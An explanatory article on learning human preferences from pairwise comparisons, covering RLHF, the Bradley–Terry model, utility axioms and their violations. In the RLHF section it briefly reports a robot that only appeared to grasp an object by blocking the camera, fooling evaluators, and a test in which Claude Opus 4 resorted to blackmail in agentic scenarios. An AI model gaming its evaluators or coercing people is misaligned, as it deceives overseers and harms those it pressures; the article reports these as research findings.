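# Learning human preferences from pairwise comparisons as a way to teach AI systems human values

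## What does it mean to learn a person's preferences from comparisons?

Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons is a way to work out what a person wants. Someone shows the person two options at a time, records which one they pick, and fits a mathematical function that gives higher scores to the options the person tends to pick. The method draws on economics, psychology and computer science. In artificial intelligence (AI), it has become a standard way to give a system a goal that nobody knows how to write down, and companies use it to train chatbots and image generators.

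Some researchers hope that learning preferences from comparisons will do more than improve chatbots. They see it as one approach to value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to infer from evidence what people value, so that no designer has to write those values down in advance. The textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) centers on using feedback from people in place of a learning goal that someone defines by hand.

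### Why designers do not simply write the objective down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In an Atari game, the reward can be the score on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder cases, a robot that should clean a table and one that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, and it is far from clear which function of them would measure how clean a table is. A designer could instead reward the robot for leaving fewer crumbs in the camera's view, but a robot that sweeps the crumbs behind a teapot would then get the same reward as one that throws them away.

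Even a simple movement is awkward to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, includes a reward formula that researchers spent two hours writing by hand to make a one-legged simulated robot do a backflip. The formula multiplies the backward roll by one plus three small bonuses: 0.3 times the robot's height, 0.1 times a term that combines motor commands with joint speeds, and 0.05 times its backward slide. The robot did flip, though much less elegantly than a robot that learned from a person's comparisons. Those weights don't follow from the idea of a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two clips and pick the better flip.

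Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that people are unlikely to write down the right objective just by thinking hard, because even small errors can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so perhaps it could pick out the objective. A reader objected in a comment that this only moves the problem. People are inconsistent, many different goals fit the same behaviour, and someone still has to specify how the behaviour counts as evidence about the goal, with the same chance of getting it wrong. Shah largely agreed. A designer can still learn an objective from choices, but has to specify a theory of how those choices relate to what the chooser wants instead of specifying the objective itself.

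### Five journeys home

In an invented example, Ines is going to visit her parents and can get there in five ways. Each way is an outcome, the general word for anything a person compares, whether a state of the world, a course of events, or a piece of text from a chatbot.

| Outcome | Cost | Door to door | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct train | €70 | 3 hours | 3.0 |
| Lift with a colleague | €15 | 4 hours | 2.2 |
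| Train with two changes | €45 | 4.5 hours | 1.4 |
| Flight | €120 | 4 hours | 0.9 |
| Night bus | €20 | 8 hours | 0.0 |

Ines prefers the direct train to the night bus if, given both, she would rather have the train. A pairwise comparison is one such judgment, and five outcomes make ten possible pairs. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers more. The last column is one such function. Its numbers are an analyst's summary of her choices, not values she has in her head.

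A preference model is any fitted model that predicts which of two outcomes a person will choose. Most predict a probability, because people waver when two options are close. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. With the scores above, it predicts that Ines will take the direct train over the lift about seven times in ten, and over the night bus about nineteen times in twenty. But a preference model doesn't have to contain scores. "She takes whatever arrives soonest, but never pays more than €100" is also a preference model, and one that Ines could read and correct. It matches the table on nine of the ten pairs and fails on the flight against the night bus.

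The cost and the hours are features, meaning measurable properties of an outcome. A model can use them to predict Ines's preferences about a sixth journey that she has never judged.

A reward model is a preference model, usually a neural network, whose scores are used to train another AI system. If a travel-booking assistant practised on thousands of imaginary trips, and the model of Ines's choices scored each one, that model would be the assistant's reward model. The assistant would then also learn any errors in the model of Ines's choices.

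A modeller fits the model to one set of comparisons, called the training data, and checks its predictions against another set, called the held-out data, which is kept out of the fitting. Distribution shift is a difference between the outcomes in the training data and the outcomes to which someone later applies the model. It occurs, for example, when someone uses a model fitted to Ines's solo trips to choose a journey for her and a newborn baby.

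The standard test is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that the model predicts correctly. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used this test on pairs of AI-generated hypotheses that scientists had scored differently. Each reward model scored both hypotheses, and a pair counted as a success when the model ranked them in the same order as the scientists had. High accuracy on such a test is much stronger evidence about pairs like those in the test than about the trip with the baby.

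### Ambitious and narrow value learning

A good model of how Ines likes to travel is still far from a model of what she values. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, distinguished two kinds of value learning in an essay on Arbital, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In ambitious value learning, an AI system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough that it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, the system learns what the person is trying to do at the moment, such as schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fix a bug without introducing new ones.

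Christiano thought the ambitious version was appealing in theory but looked very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and a full account of their values would have to cover matters they have barely considered, such as which kinds of creatures matter morally. The narrow version looks tractable but may not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine will make long-term plans that no human would have thought of, and knowing what errands someone wants done gives little guidance about such plans.

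Christiano replied to this worry that some narrow goals are far-reaching. For instance, people want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they use and to understand better what they want. A system might learn such goals without resolving any deep moral conflict, and it could keep asking questions as circumstances changed. The argument has some merit, but it requires the system to learn a robust version of "effective control", which is much harder to judge from a pair of clips than a backflip is. Christiano concedes in the essay that the link between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems is poorly understood.

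Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow kind slightly differently, as learning to produce the behaviour people want within some domain, with no guarantee about new circumstances. The domain can be as small as a person's taste in food or as broad as their life goals. Nearly all research on preference learning is narrow in this sense. A narrow system can still become more skilled than its supervisor. Imitating her would limit it to her level, but it can exceed that level by learning from her judgments, because she can often recognise good behaviour that she could not perform herself.

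Shah describes ambitious value learning as a way to define the right objective, assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data. The data could even include what a person does when placed in simulated worlds with false memories. These assumptions rule out distribution shift, but anyone working with a few thousand real comparisons still faces it. Even under these assumptions, Shah expected ambitious value learning to be difficult and thought it was probably the wrong goal.

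### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of pairwise comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to domains where a reward function is hard to design, and illustrates the difficulty with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", the question of which poem is better has no right answer, or at least none that a program could look up. Lambert also warns that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish between "value" in reinforcement learning, which is a numerical estimate of future reward, and "value" in discussions of AI alignment, which is a moral or ethical principle.

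The procedure has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and say which of the two is better.
2. Developers fit a reward model that reproduces those judgments.
3. Developers train the system by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the middle step exists because human judgments are expensive, so a model that predicts them replaces people during most of the training. People compare outputs instead of scoring them because their scores are inconsistent. For a language model, developers usually begin with ordinary fine-tuning on instructions so that the outputs are worth comparing. They can repeat the cycle with new comparisons as the system improves.

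Earlier researchers had learned from human rankings in small problems, often using hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to neural networks. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, lasting one to two seconds each, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said that they could not be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the system kept training against the current reward model, and the person kept receiving new clips. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI, the robot gathered about 70 hours of experience during that period.

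The backflip has no official score, so the only evidence of success is that it looks like a backflip, and the paper's own authors made the comparisons. Tasks with a known reward provide firmer evidence. The researchers hid that reward from the system and used it only to score the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system performed nearly as well with 700 human comparisons per task as one trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 spent on computing.

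The researchers also tried scores in place of comparisons. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned to predict comparisons worked much better than one that learned to predict the true reward as a number. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent about which clip was better than about how good a clip was.

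Two failures in this work foreshadow later problems. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and rallied endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that as the system explored, the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations on which nobody had given feedback, and it could guess too high. This is distribution shift, caused here by the system's own learning. In the other failure, the reward model accurately learned a mistake that the human evaluators made. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

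### Where comparisons stand in 2026

Several AI developers still use reward models trained on comparisons, but these models have changed in form and are now used alongside other training methods. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists RLHF as a training stage for the larger of its two models, but not the smaller one. The larger model was also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, the reward model is itself a language model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores and ranks them. It does this for every pair of answers to a prompt, so a machine now makes most of the comparisons. Human votes still matter a great deal for image generation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) studies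 a reward model trained on millions of them.

The main alternative to pairwise comparison is the rubric, a written list of criteria with a weight for each. According to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pairwise verdict reduces every consideration to one bit and doesn't show which parts of an answer were good or bad, whereas a judge with a rubric checks each criterion separately and adds up the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in using rubrics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks whose results are hard to check, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which needs a lot of human annotation, with rubrics and a language model that acts as judge. It still uses a small and varied set of human annotations.

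Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved towards written principles. Its *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, says that the vast majority of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models used standard RLHF data from chats in which the model never used tools on its own. That had been enough for chatbots, but in fictional tests where the model acted as an agent, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic concluded that this behaviour came mostly from the earlier training on text and that the chat data had failed to discourage it. It has since added documents about Claude's constitution, its statement of the values Claude should have, and examples that explain why one action is better than another. Anthropic also still uses comparisons. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, lists "preference selection" among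 the jobs for which it engages crowd workers.

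## Why might comparing outcomes lead to what a person values?

Companies train AI systems on comparisons because the results are useful, which doesn't show that comparisons could reveal what a person values. The argument for that is older than AI and comes from economics:

1. What a person values shows up in which outcomes they prefer.
2. If those preferences are consistent enough, a single utility function captures all of them, including preferences between risky options.
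3. An analyst can work out that function by asking the person to compare things.
4. An AI system that seeks outcomes with high utility will then seek what the person values.

The first step treats values as only preferences, which is disputable. The second and third come from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. AI researchers still depend on the idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that RLHF and the methods that learn from people's behaviour all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

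### From an order to a scale

Suppose Ines compares her five journeys home and ranks them as in the earlier table: direct train, lift, train with two changes, flight, night bus. The scores 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.0 record that order, but so do 1,000, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why this matters when outcomes depend on chance. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only an order, an analyst could equally replace the 5 with 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5 against 3.

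Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, got round this by adding lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, to the options people compare. Ines might have to choose between the lift for certain and a lottery that gives her either the direct train or the night bus. She will enter the lottery if it almost always gives the train, and take the lift if it almost always gives the bus. Somewhere in between, she won't mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of the train is 75%, the lift has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where the bus has 0 and the train has 1. The end points are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If the bus had 1 and the train had 5, the lift would have 4. On either scale, the step from bus to lift is three times the step from lift to train.

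This works for every lottery only if Ines's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes the train at least as much as the lift, and the lift at least as much as the bus, then she likes the train at least as much as the bus.
- Continuity: if one option is worse than a second and a third is better, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle.
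- Independence: if she likes the train at least as much as the lift, she still does when each of them comes with the same chance of ending up with some third thing instead.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u makes the following true: of any two lotteries, the person prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

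EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Once the zero point and unit are chosen, only one such function fits. An analyst could therefore ask Ines a few questions, derive five numbers, and use them to predict her choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over her five journeys. But the numbers are only relative. The train may have a utility of 1 because Ines loves it or because she dislikes the other journeys even more.

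The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ines preferred the lift to the train, the flight to the lift, and the train to the flight. If she had a train ticket, she would swap it for the lift, swap the lift for the flight, and then pay a euro to get her train ticket back. She would end up with the same ticket and one euro less, and someone could repeat the trades with her.

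### The proof as a recipe

The proof of the theorem builds the utility function instead of merely showing that one exists. Jan Kirchner, then a PhD student in computational neuroscience, took it literally as a set of instructions in *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong:

1. Write down all the elementary outcomes.
2. Have the person compare them in pairs, and sort them from worst to best. Give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.
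3. For each outcome in between, offer lotteries between the worst and the best until one of them is exactly as good to the person as the outcome itself. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the utility.

According to the post, sorting 1,000 outcomes takes 3,000 comparisons and sorting 100,000 takes 500,000. Both figures are too low by a factor of about three. They match n times the base-10 logarithm of n, but the logarithm should be to base 2 because a comparison has two possible answers. The exact minimum comes from counting the possible orders. There are n! ways to order n outcomes, and even a well-chosen comparison may rule out only half of those that remain, so a method that must always succeed needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. Ines's five journeys have 120 possible orders and need seven comparisons, three fewer than the ten possible pairs. A thousand outcomes need at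 least 8,530 comparisons, and 100,000 need about 1.5 million. At four seconds per comparison, which was typical for the video clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, sorting 1,000 outcomes would take nine and a half hours and sorting 100,000 would take about 42 working weeks.

The outcomes don't strictly need to be sorted, because the third step uses only the best and worst, and finding those two among 1,000 takes about 1,500 comparisons. When a reader pointed this out, Kirchner agreed, and explained that the proof sketch on Wikipedia had included the sort and that a sorted list would be a useful fallback if the lotteries proved too hard. They might well be too hard, given how many questions they require. If each lottery question halves the range in which an outcome's utility could lie, narrowing that range to less than 0.01 takes seven questions, or about 7,000 for the 998 outcomes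 between the best and worst.

The post also contains an error in the third step. Its worst outcome is stubbing a toe, its best is an ice cream sandwich, and mushroom risotto is somewhere in between. In the example, a person is indifferent between the risotto and a lottery with a 45% chance of the stubbed toe and a 55% chance of the sandwich, and the risotto is given a utility of about 0.45. The correct utility is 0.55, because the lottery is worth 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 1. Repeating the error for every outcome would reverse the scale, because someone who accepts a higher chance of a stubbed toe in place of an outcome must like that outcome less, but it would be given a higher utility.

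### What a statistical model can repair

The first instruction is impossible to follow because nobody can list every outcome that matters to a person, and some of the best may be ones that no one has thought of. Kirchner hoped that a smaller set of simple outcomes might be enough, with the utilities of complicated outcomes calculated from theirs. A reader replied that the value of having both chocolate and vanilla ice cream is not generally the sum of the values of having each, and Kirchner accepted the point. Expected utility adds up the utilities of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but this doesn't imply that the utility of a combined outcome is the sum of the utilities of its parts.

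A statistical model avoids the list because it can learn from a sample and use features to score journeys that Ines has never judged. Kirchner claimed this advantage for a neural network over a rating table like the one used in chess, where every newcomer starts with the same score however much they resemble a known player. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives some mathematical support for learning from a sample. It proves that, under certain conditions, any preferences that fit all of a person's choices converge on the person's real ones as the number of choices grows. One condition is that there are no broad regions of indifference. Another result covers choices that contain errors. But both results describe what happens in the long run, and 900 comparisons may fall well short of that.

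The second problem is that people make mistakes. To place a new outcome in a sorted list of 1,000, an efficient method first compares it with the one in the middle, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. If the person misreads the first question, all later comparisons are in the wrong half, and the method has no way to correct the mistake. Someone who answered 1% of 8,530 questions wrongly would make about 85 mistakes.

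Statistical models allow for inconsistent answers by assuming that people perceive the utility of an outcome with some random error each time they judge it, which is why they waver when two options are close. The modeller looks for the utility scores that make all the answers most probable, so the other answers limit how far one careless answer shifts the scores.

This assumption might also make the lotteries unnecessary. If people waver more between outcomes that are close in utility, then how often they waver shows how far apart the outcomes are. Kirchner suggested this after training a small neural network on simulated choices, and it would save thousands of tedious questions. But how reliably someone picks an option is a poor guide to how much they care about it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake in an answer with replacing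 dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally large. They add that real datasets usually contain each pair only once, which leaves no frequency to observe. A model can partly make up for that by pooling similar pairs, but it would still treat these two improvements as equal. A lottery would show the difference, since hardly anyone would risk dangerous medical advice to avoid a typo.

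### When people break the axioms

The third fault is that people's preferences often violate the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on which lottery the person has chosen.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
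| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Offered the first two, many people take lottery 2, the certain $2,400. Offered the last two, many of the same people take lottery 3, with its slightly smaller chance of a slightly larger prize. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function can produce both. Give $0 a utility of 0. Preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 means that

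u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400),

or, after subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides, 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500). Preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 means that 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400), which is exactly the opposite.

The person's choices violate the independence axiom. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery the person picks, so they shouldn't affect the choice. On the remaining tickets, lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3 and lottery 2 to lottery 4. An analyst who followed the recipe with this person would get conflicting utilities for $2,400 from the two pairs.

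People who choose this way usually explain that winning nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Their choices are consistent with the theorem if "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" counts as a separate outcome. But this makes learning from comparisons much harder. If an outcome changes with the alternatives on offer, there are far more outcomes to judge, and an answer in one setting no longer constrains the answer in another.

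This conflict remains in RLHF, but it is hard to see because people compare finished outputs and almost never lotteries. Training maximises the average score, which assumes the independence axiom, and people who would accept a slightly lower average in exchange for certainty had no chance to express that preference.

Cycles are easier to observe. Suppose Ines always preferred the lift to the train, the flight to the lift, and the train to the flight. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those three pairs would give all three journeys the same score, and so predict even odds for choices she makes without hesitation. Averaging cycles away like this is right if they are only carelessness. Garagnani, in *Identifying nontransitive preferences*, tested whether they are, using response times and choice frequencies to separate real preferences from noise. In two datasets, a substantial share of the violations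 of transitivity were genuine, and no model that combines transitive preferences with noisy choices could account for them. Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, report that real preference data commonly fail to fit a single ranking, and offer a statistical model that doesn't impose one. Their model can describe a cycle, but it doesn't give each outcome the single score that reinforcement learning needs.

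The other two axioms, completeness and continuity, can also be questioned. Completeness requires that people can compare any two outcomes, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that they can always compare very different goods, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. A form that must be answered hides this problem, because everyone who fills it in appears to have a preference. Many people also say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, in exchange for $10, which would violate continuity. Yet the same people would take the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 note, so the axiom may describe their preferences more accurately than their own statements do.

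How much this matters depends on whether the theorem is meant to describe how people choose or how they would want to choose after thinking it over. Experiments have challenged expected utility as a description of actual choices since the middle of the last century. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify fitting a single score, although essentially none of its conditions hold. Preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive, and have many dimensions. The axioms do better as an account of how people would want to choose. On that reading, a fitted utility function corrects Ines's mistakes. But someone has to decide which of her inconsistencies are mistakes and which reflect something she cares about, such as certainty, and her choices alone don't determine that.

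### Ratings

Asking people which of two outcomes is better may give more accurate answers than asking them to rate each one from 0 to 100, even though ratings seem to provide more information. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Nihar Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments, each with 100 online workers. Some workers gave numbers and others compared pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which was higher. When workers estimated distances between cities, 46% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Direct comparison did better on all seven tasks and took less time, partly because one comparison covers two items.

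The results were weaker for the two tasks most like judging values, which were rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results. These tasks had no right answer, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. Direct comparison lowered disagreement only from 31% to 29% for taglines and from 27% to 22% for search results.

A comparison carries less information than a rating, so comparisons give better estimates only if the answers are sufficiently less noisy. With n ratings spread evenly over d items, the expected squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ is the noise in a single rating. The error from comparisons shrinks with n at the same rate, so collecting more data won't change which method is more accurate. That depends on the noise in each method, as *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also concludes. Shah, Parekh and colleagues advise trying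 both methods on a few questions with known answers, which is practical for distances between cities but hard for values.

Ratings can also show how much better one response is than another. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives examples in which one response was rated higher but the other was ranked higher, and others in which the ranking didn't record a large gap in ratings. Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons are inadequate without this information. For example, one chatbot might correct a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes the style on two questions, each worth 0.2. The second wins two comparisons out of three. They prove that if the data show only which of two responses to the same question is better, no algorithm can always find the model that its developer would prefer. Such trade-offs also occur in practice. When they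 followed 100 held-out examples through one training run, the average improved but 27 ended up worse than they had started.

The proof applies to comparisons within a single question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were able to measure strength of preference using only comparisons because some of those comparisons involved lotteries. A developer could similarly ask which of two whole chatbots someone prefers.

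Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers said this took only 6–10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage must come from testing the model on the kind of answer it was trained to predict, and the labellers didn't actually pay. Still, this is reasonable evidence that people can say how much an improvement matters to them with little extra effort. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early interface offered eight degrees of preference, but almost all developers discard this information by reducing such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

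### Demonstrations and stated principles

Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations, which are recordings of what a person does, and infers the reward the person seems to be pursuing. Behaviour is plentiful, often requires the person to give something up, and includes options that no researcher would have thought to offer. It is also hard to interpret. If Ines takes the night bus every month, she may like it, or she may always book too late for the train. A pairwise comparison between the bus and the train rules out the second explanation, because both are available.

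To learn from the bookings alone, a system would need a model of how she plans. Rohin Shah, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2020), described one way to get it. If researchers already know what a person wants in some situations, they can learn the person's biases there and use them to interpret behaviour elsewhere. Shah called this version unrealistic in practice because it assumes part of the problem is already solved. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task, while comparisons don't. Comparisons still have to be interpreted, though, because a comparison is also a choice. According to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), an article on recommender systems, explains that watching people's choices can't show what they want or what is best for them.

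Unlike a comparison, a stated principle gives a reason and applies to cases that nobody has judged. Written feedback such as "helpful but could be more concise" tells a developer what to change, but the conclusion of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* warns that language is hard to formalise, and lists learning from principles among the field's open questions. Principles also tend to be vague about trade-offs. Ines may say she cares about both time and money without knowing how many euros an hour is worth to her, and a dozen well-chosen comparisons would give a fair estimate.

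Her choices can also contradict a rule she sincerely states. She might say she would never pay more than €100, for example, but choose the flight over the night bus.

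## How are comparisons turned into a utility function?

The idea that people judge each outcome with some random error goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 proposed using it to measure preferences. Suppose that on Monday Ines prefers taking a train with two changes to flying, but on Thursday, when she is tired, she prefers flying. In Thurstone's account, each outcome makes a partly random impression on her, and she picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment.

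### From wavering to a formula

Let u_A be the utility of outcome A, and suppose that Ines's impression of A is u_A plus an error from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Her impression of B has an independent error of the same typical size. The difference between the two impressions then also follows a bell curve, centred on u_A − u_B, with standard deviation σ√2. She picks A whenever that difference is above zero, so

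P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x), the cumulative normal, is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. If A and B are equally good, the formula gives Φ(0), which is one half.

Kirchner gives the same derivation in the LessWrong post on utility functions, but writes the error function, erf, where the formula needs Φ. The error function runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0, so the post's formula gives Ines zero probability of picking A when A and B are equally good. The correct form in terms of erf is ½[1 + erf((u_A − u_B)/(2σ))]. This mistake doesn't affect the rest of the post, because Kirchner replaces the normal curve with a logistic one before fitting anything.

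The logistic version is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)).

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen ways to derive it. One of them keeps Thurstone's account and changes only the distribution of the error. If an impression averages many small sensations, its error is roughly normal. If it reflects the strongest of those sensations, the error typically follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the choice probabilities exactly logistic. People choose the logistic model mainly because it is easier to compute and usually fits data about as well as the normal one. Hardly anyone chooses it because they believe impressions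 form this way.

The logistic version also makes comparisons simple to combine, because odds multiply along a chain. Suppose Ines picks journey A over journey B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 73 of 100. Each has odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The odds of A over C should then be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, so she should pick A 88 times in 100. Thurstone's version, which uses the normal curve, predicts 89. The gap matters more when one option is strongly preferred. Across four steps of this size, the logistic version gives the worse option a 1.8% chance of being picked, compared with 0.7% in Thurstone's.

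### Finding the scores

Finding the scores that make Ines's recorded answers most probable means minimising a quantity called the loss, which adds up one term for every comparison:

loss = log(1 + e^−(u_winner − u_loser)).

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her actual choice. A comparison adds 0.69 if the model scores the two outcomes equally, 0.31 if it scores the winner one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower. Developers minimise the same loss when they train a reward model on human choices.

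Now suppose Ines also compares A directly with C, and picks A only 60 times out of 100 instead of 88. She could have a good reason. Perhaps B is €15 cheaper than A, and C is €15 cheaper than B. She might ignore a saving of €15 but find €30 tempting.

The fit starts by giving all three journeys a score of zero, which predicts 100 wins for each in its 200 comparisons. A actually has 133 wins, B has 100 and C has 67. The slides that accompany *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the next step as observed minus predicted, meaning that each score moves in proportion to the difference between its actual and predicted wins. If the analyst moves it by 0.01 per win, A rises to 0.33, C falls to −0.33 and B stays at zero. The new scores predict more wins for A, so the second step is smaller and takes A to 0.42. The third takes it to 0.45, and the process settles with neighbouring scores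 about 0.46 apart. The loss for a table of scores has no local minima in which the process could get stuck, so it would reach the same result from any starting point.

These scores predict that A beats B 61 times, B beats C 61 times, and A beats C 72 times. Each prediction differs from the actual count in Ines's choices by more than 11 wins.

### What the scores lose

The process stops when every outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The prediction for A is 61.4 wins over B and 71.6 over C, which add up to its actual total of 133. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model has the highest entropy of all the models that match these totals, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond them. But it also means that, for a given set of pairs, the scores depend only on the totals, so each row below would give exactly the same scores.

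| A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 73 | 60 |
| 61 | 61 | 72 |
| 50 | 50 | 83 |
| 33 | 33 | 100 |

In the last row, Ines usually prefers B to A and C to B, but always prefers A to C. Her preferences are circular, but the fitted scores still rank A first, B second and C third, with the same gaps as before.

Chance is a poor explanation for the misfit in the first row, because a correct model would produce a mismatch that large only about twice in 100,000 repetitions. Switching to a different curve wouldn't help. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain that a family of models based on score differences, including Thurstone's, shares a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the winner does in the more one-sided of those two pairs.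 So any such model that gets those two pairs right must predict at least 73 wins for A over C.

The underlying problem is that a set of scores has fewer free numbers than there are pairs. Five journeys form ten pairs, and each pair could have its own probability, but five scores provide only four free numbers, since adding the same amount to all of them changes none of the probabilities. With 1,000 outcomes, there are 999 free numbers for 499,500 pairs. Having fewer numbers to estimate lets an analyst predict hundreds of thousands of pairs from a few thousand answers, but the predictions are accurate only to the extent that the pairs' probabilities follow from the scores.

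Held-out accuracy can fail to reveal the problem. The fitted scores correctly identify the favourite in all three of Ines's pairs, so they would predict about 69% of new, similar answers correctly, which is the best any model could do. To detect the problem, the analyst has to compare the predicted probabilities with how often Ines chose each journey.

### When one score per outcome is enough

Most work on this model assumes that the scores exist and studies how quickly an analyst can find them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines when they exist. Each outcome must be able to have a positive number such that, for every pair in the data, the odds of choosing one over the other equal the ratio of their numbers. The scores are the logarithms of those numbers. For Ines, the first two pairs require numbers for A,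 B and C in the proportions 7.3, 2.7 and 1. Her odds of choosing A over C would then have to be 7.3, but they are 1.5, so no such scores exist for her.

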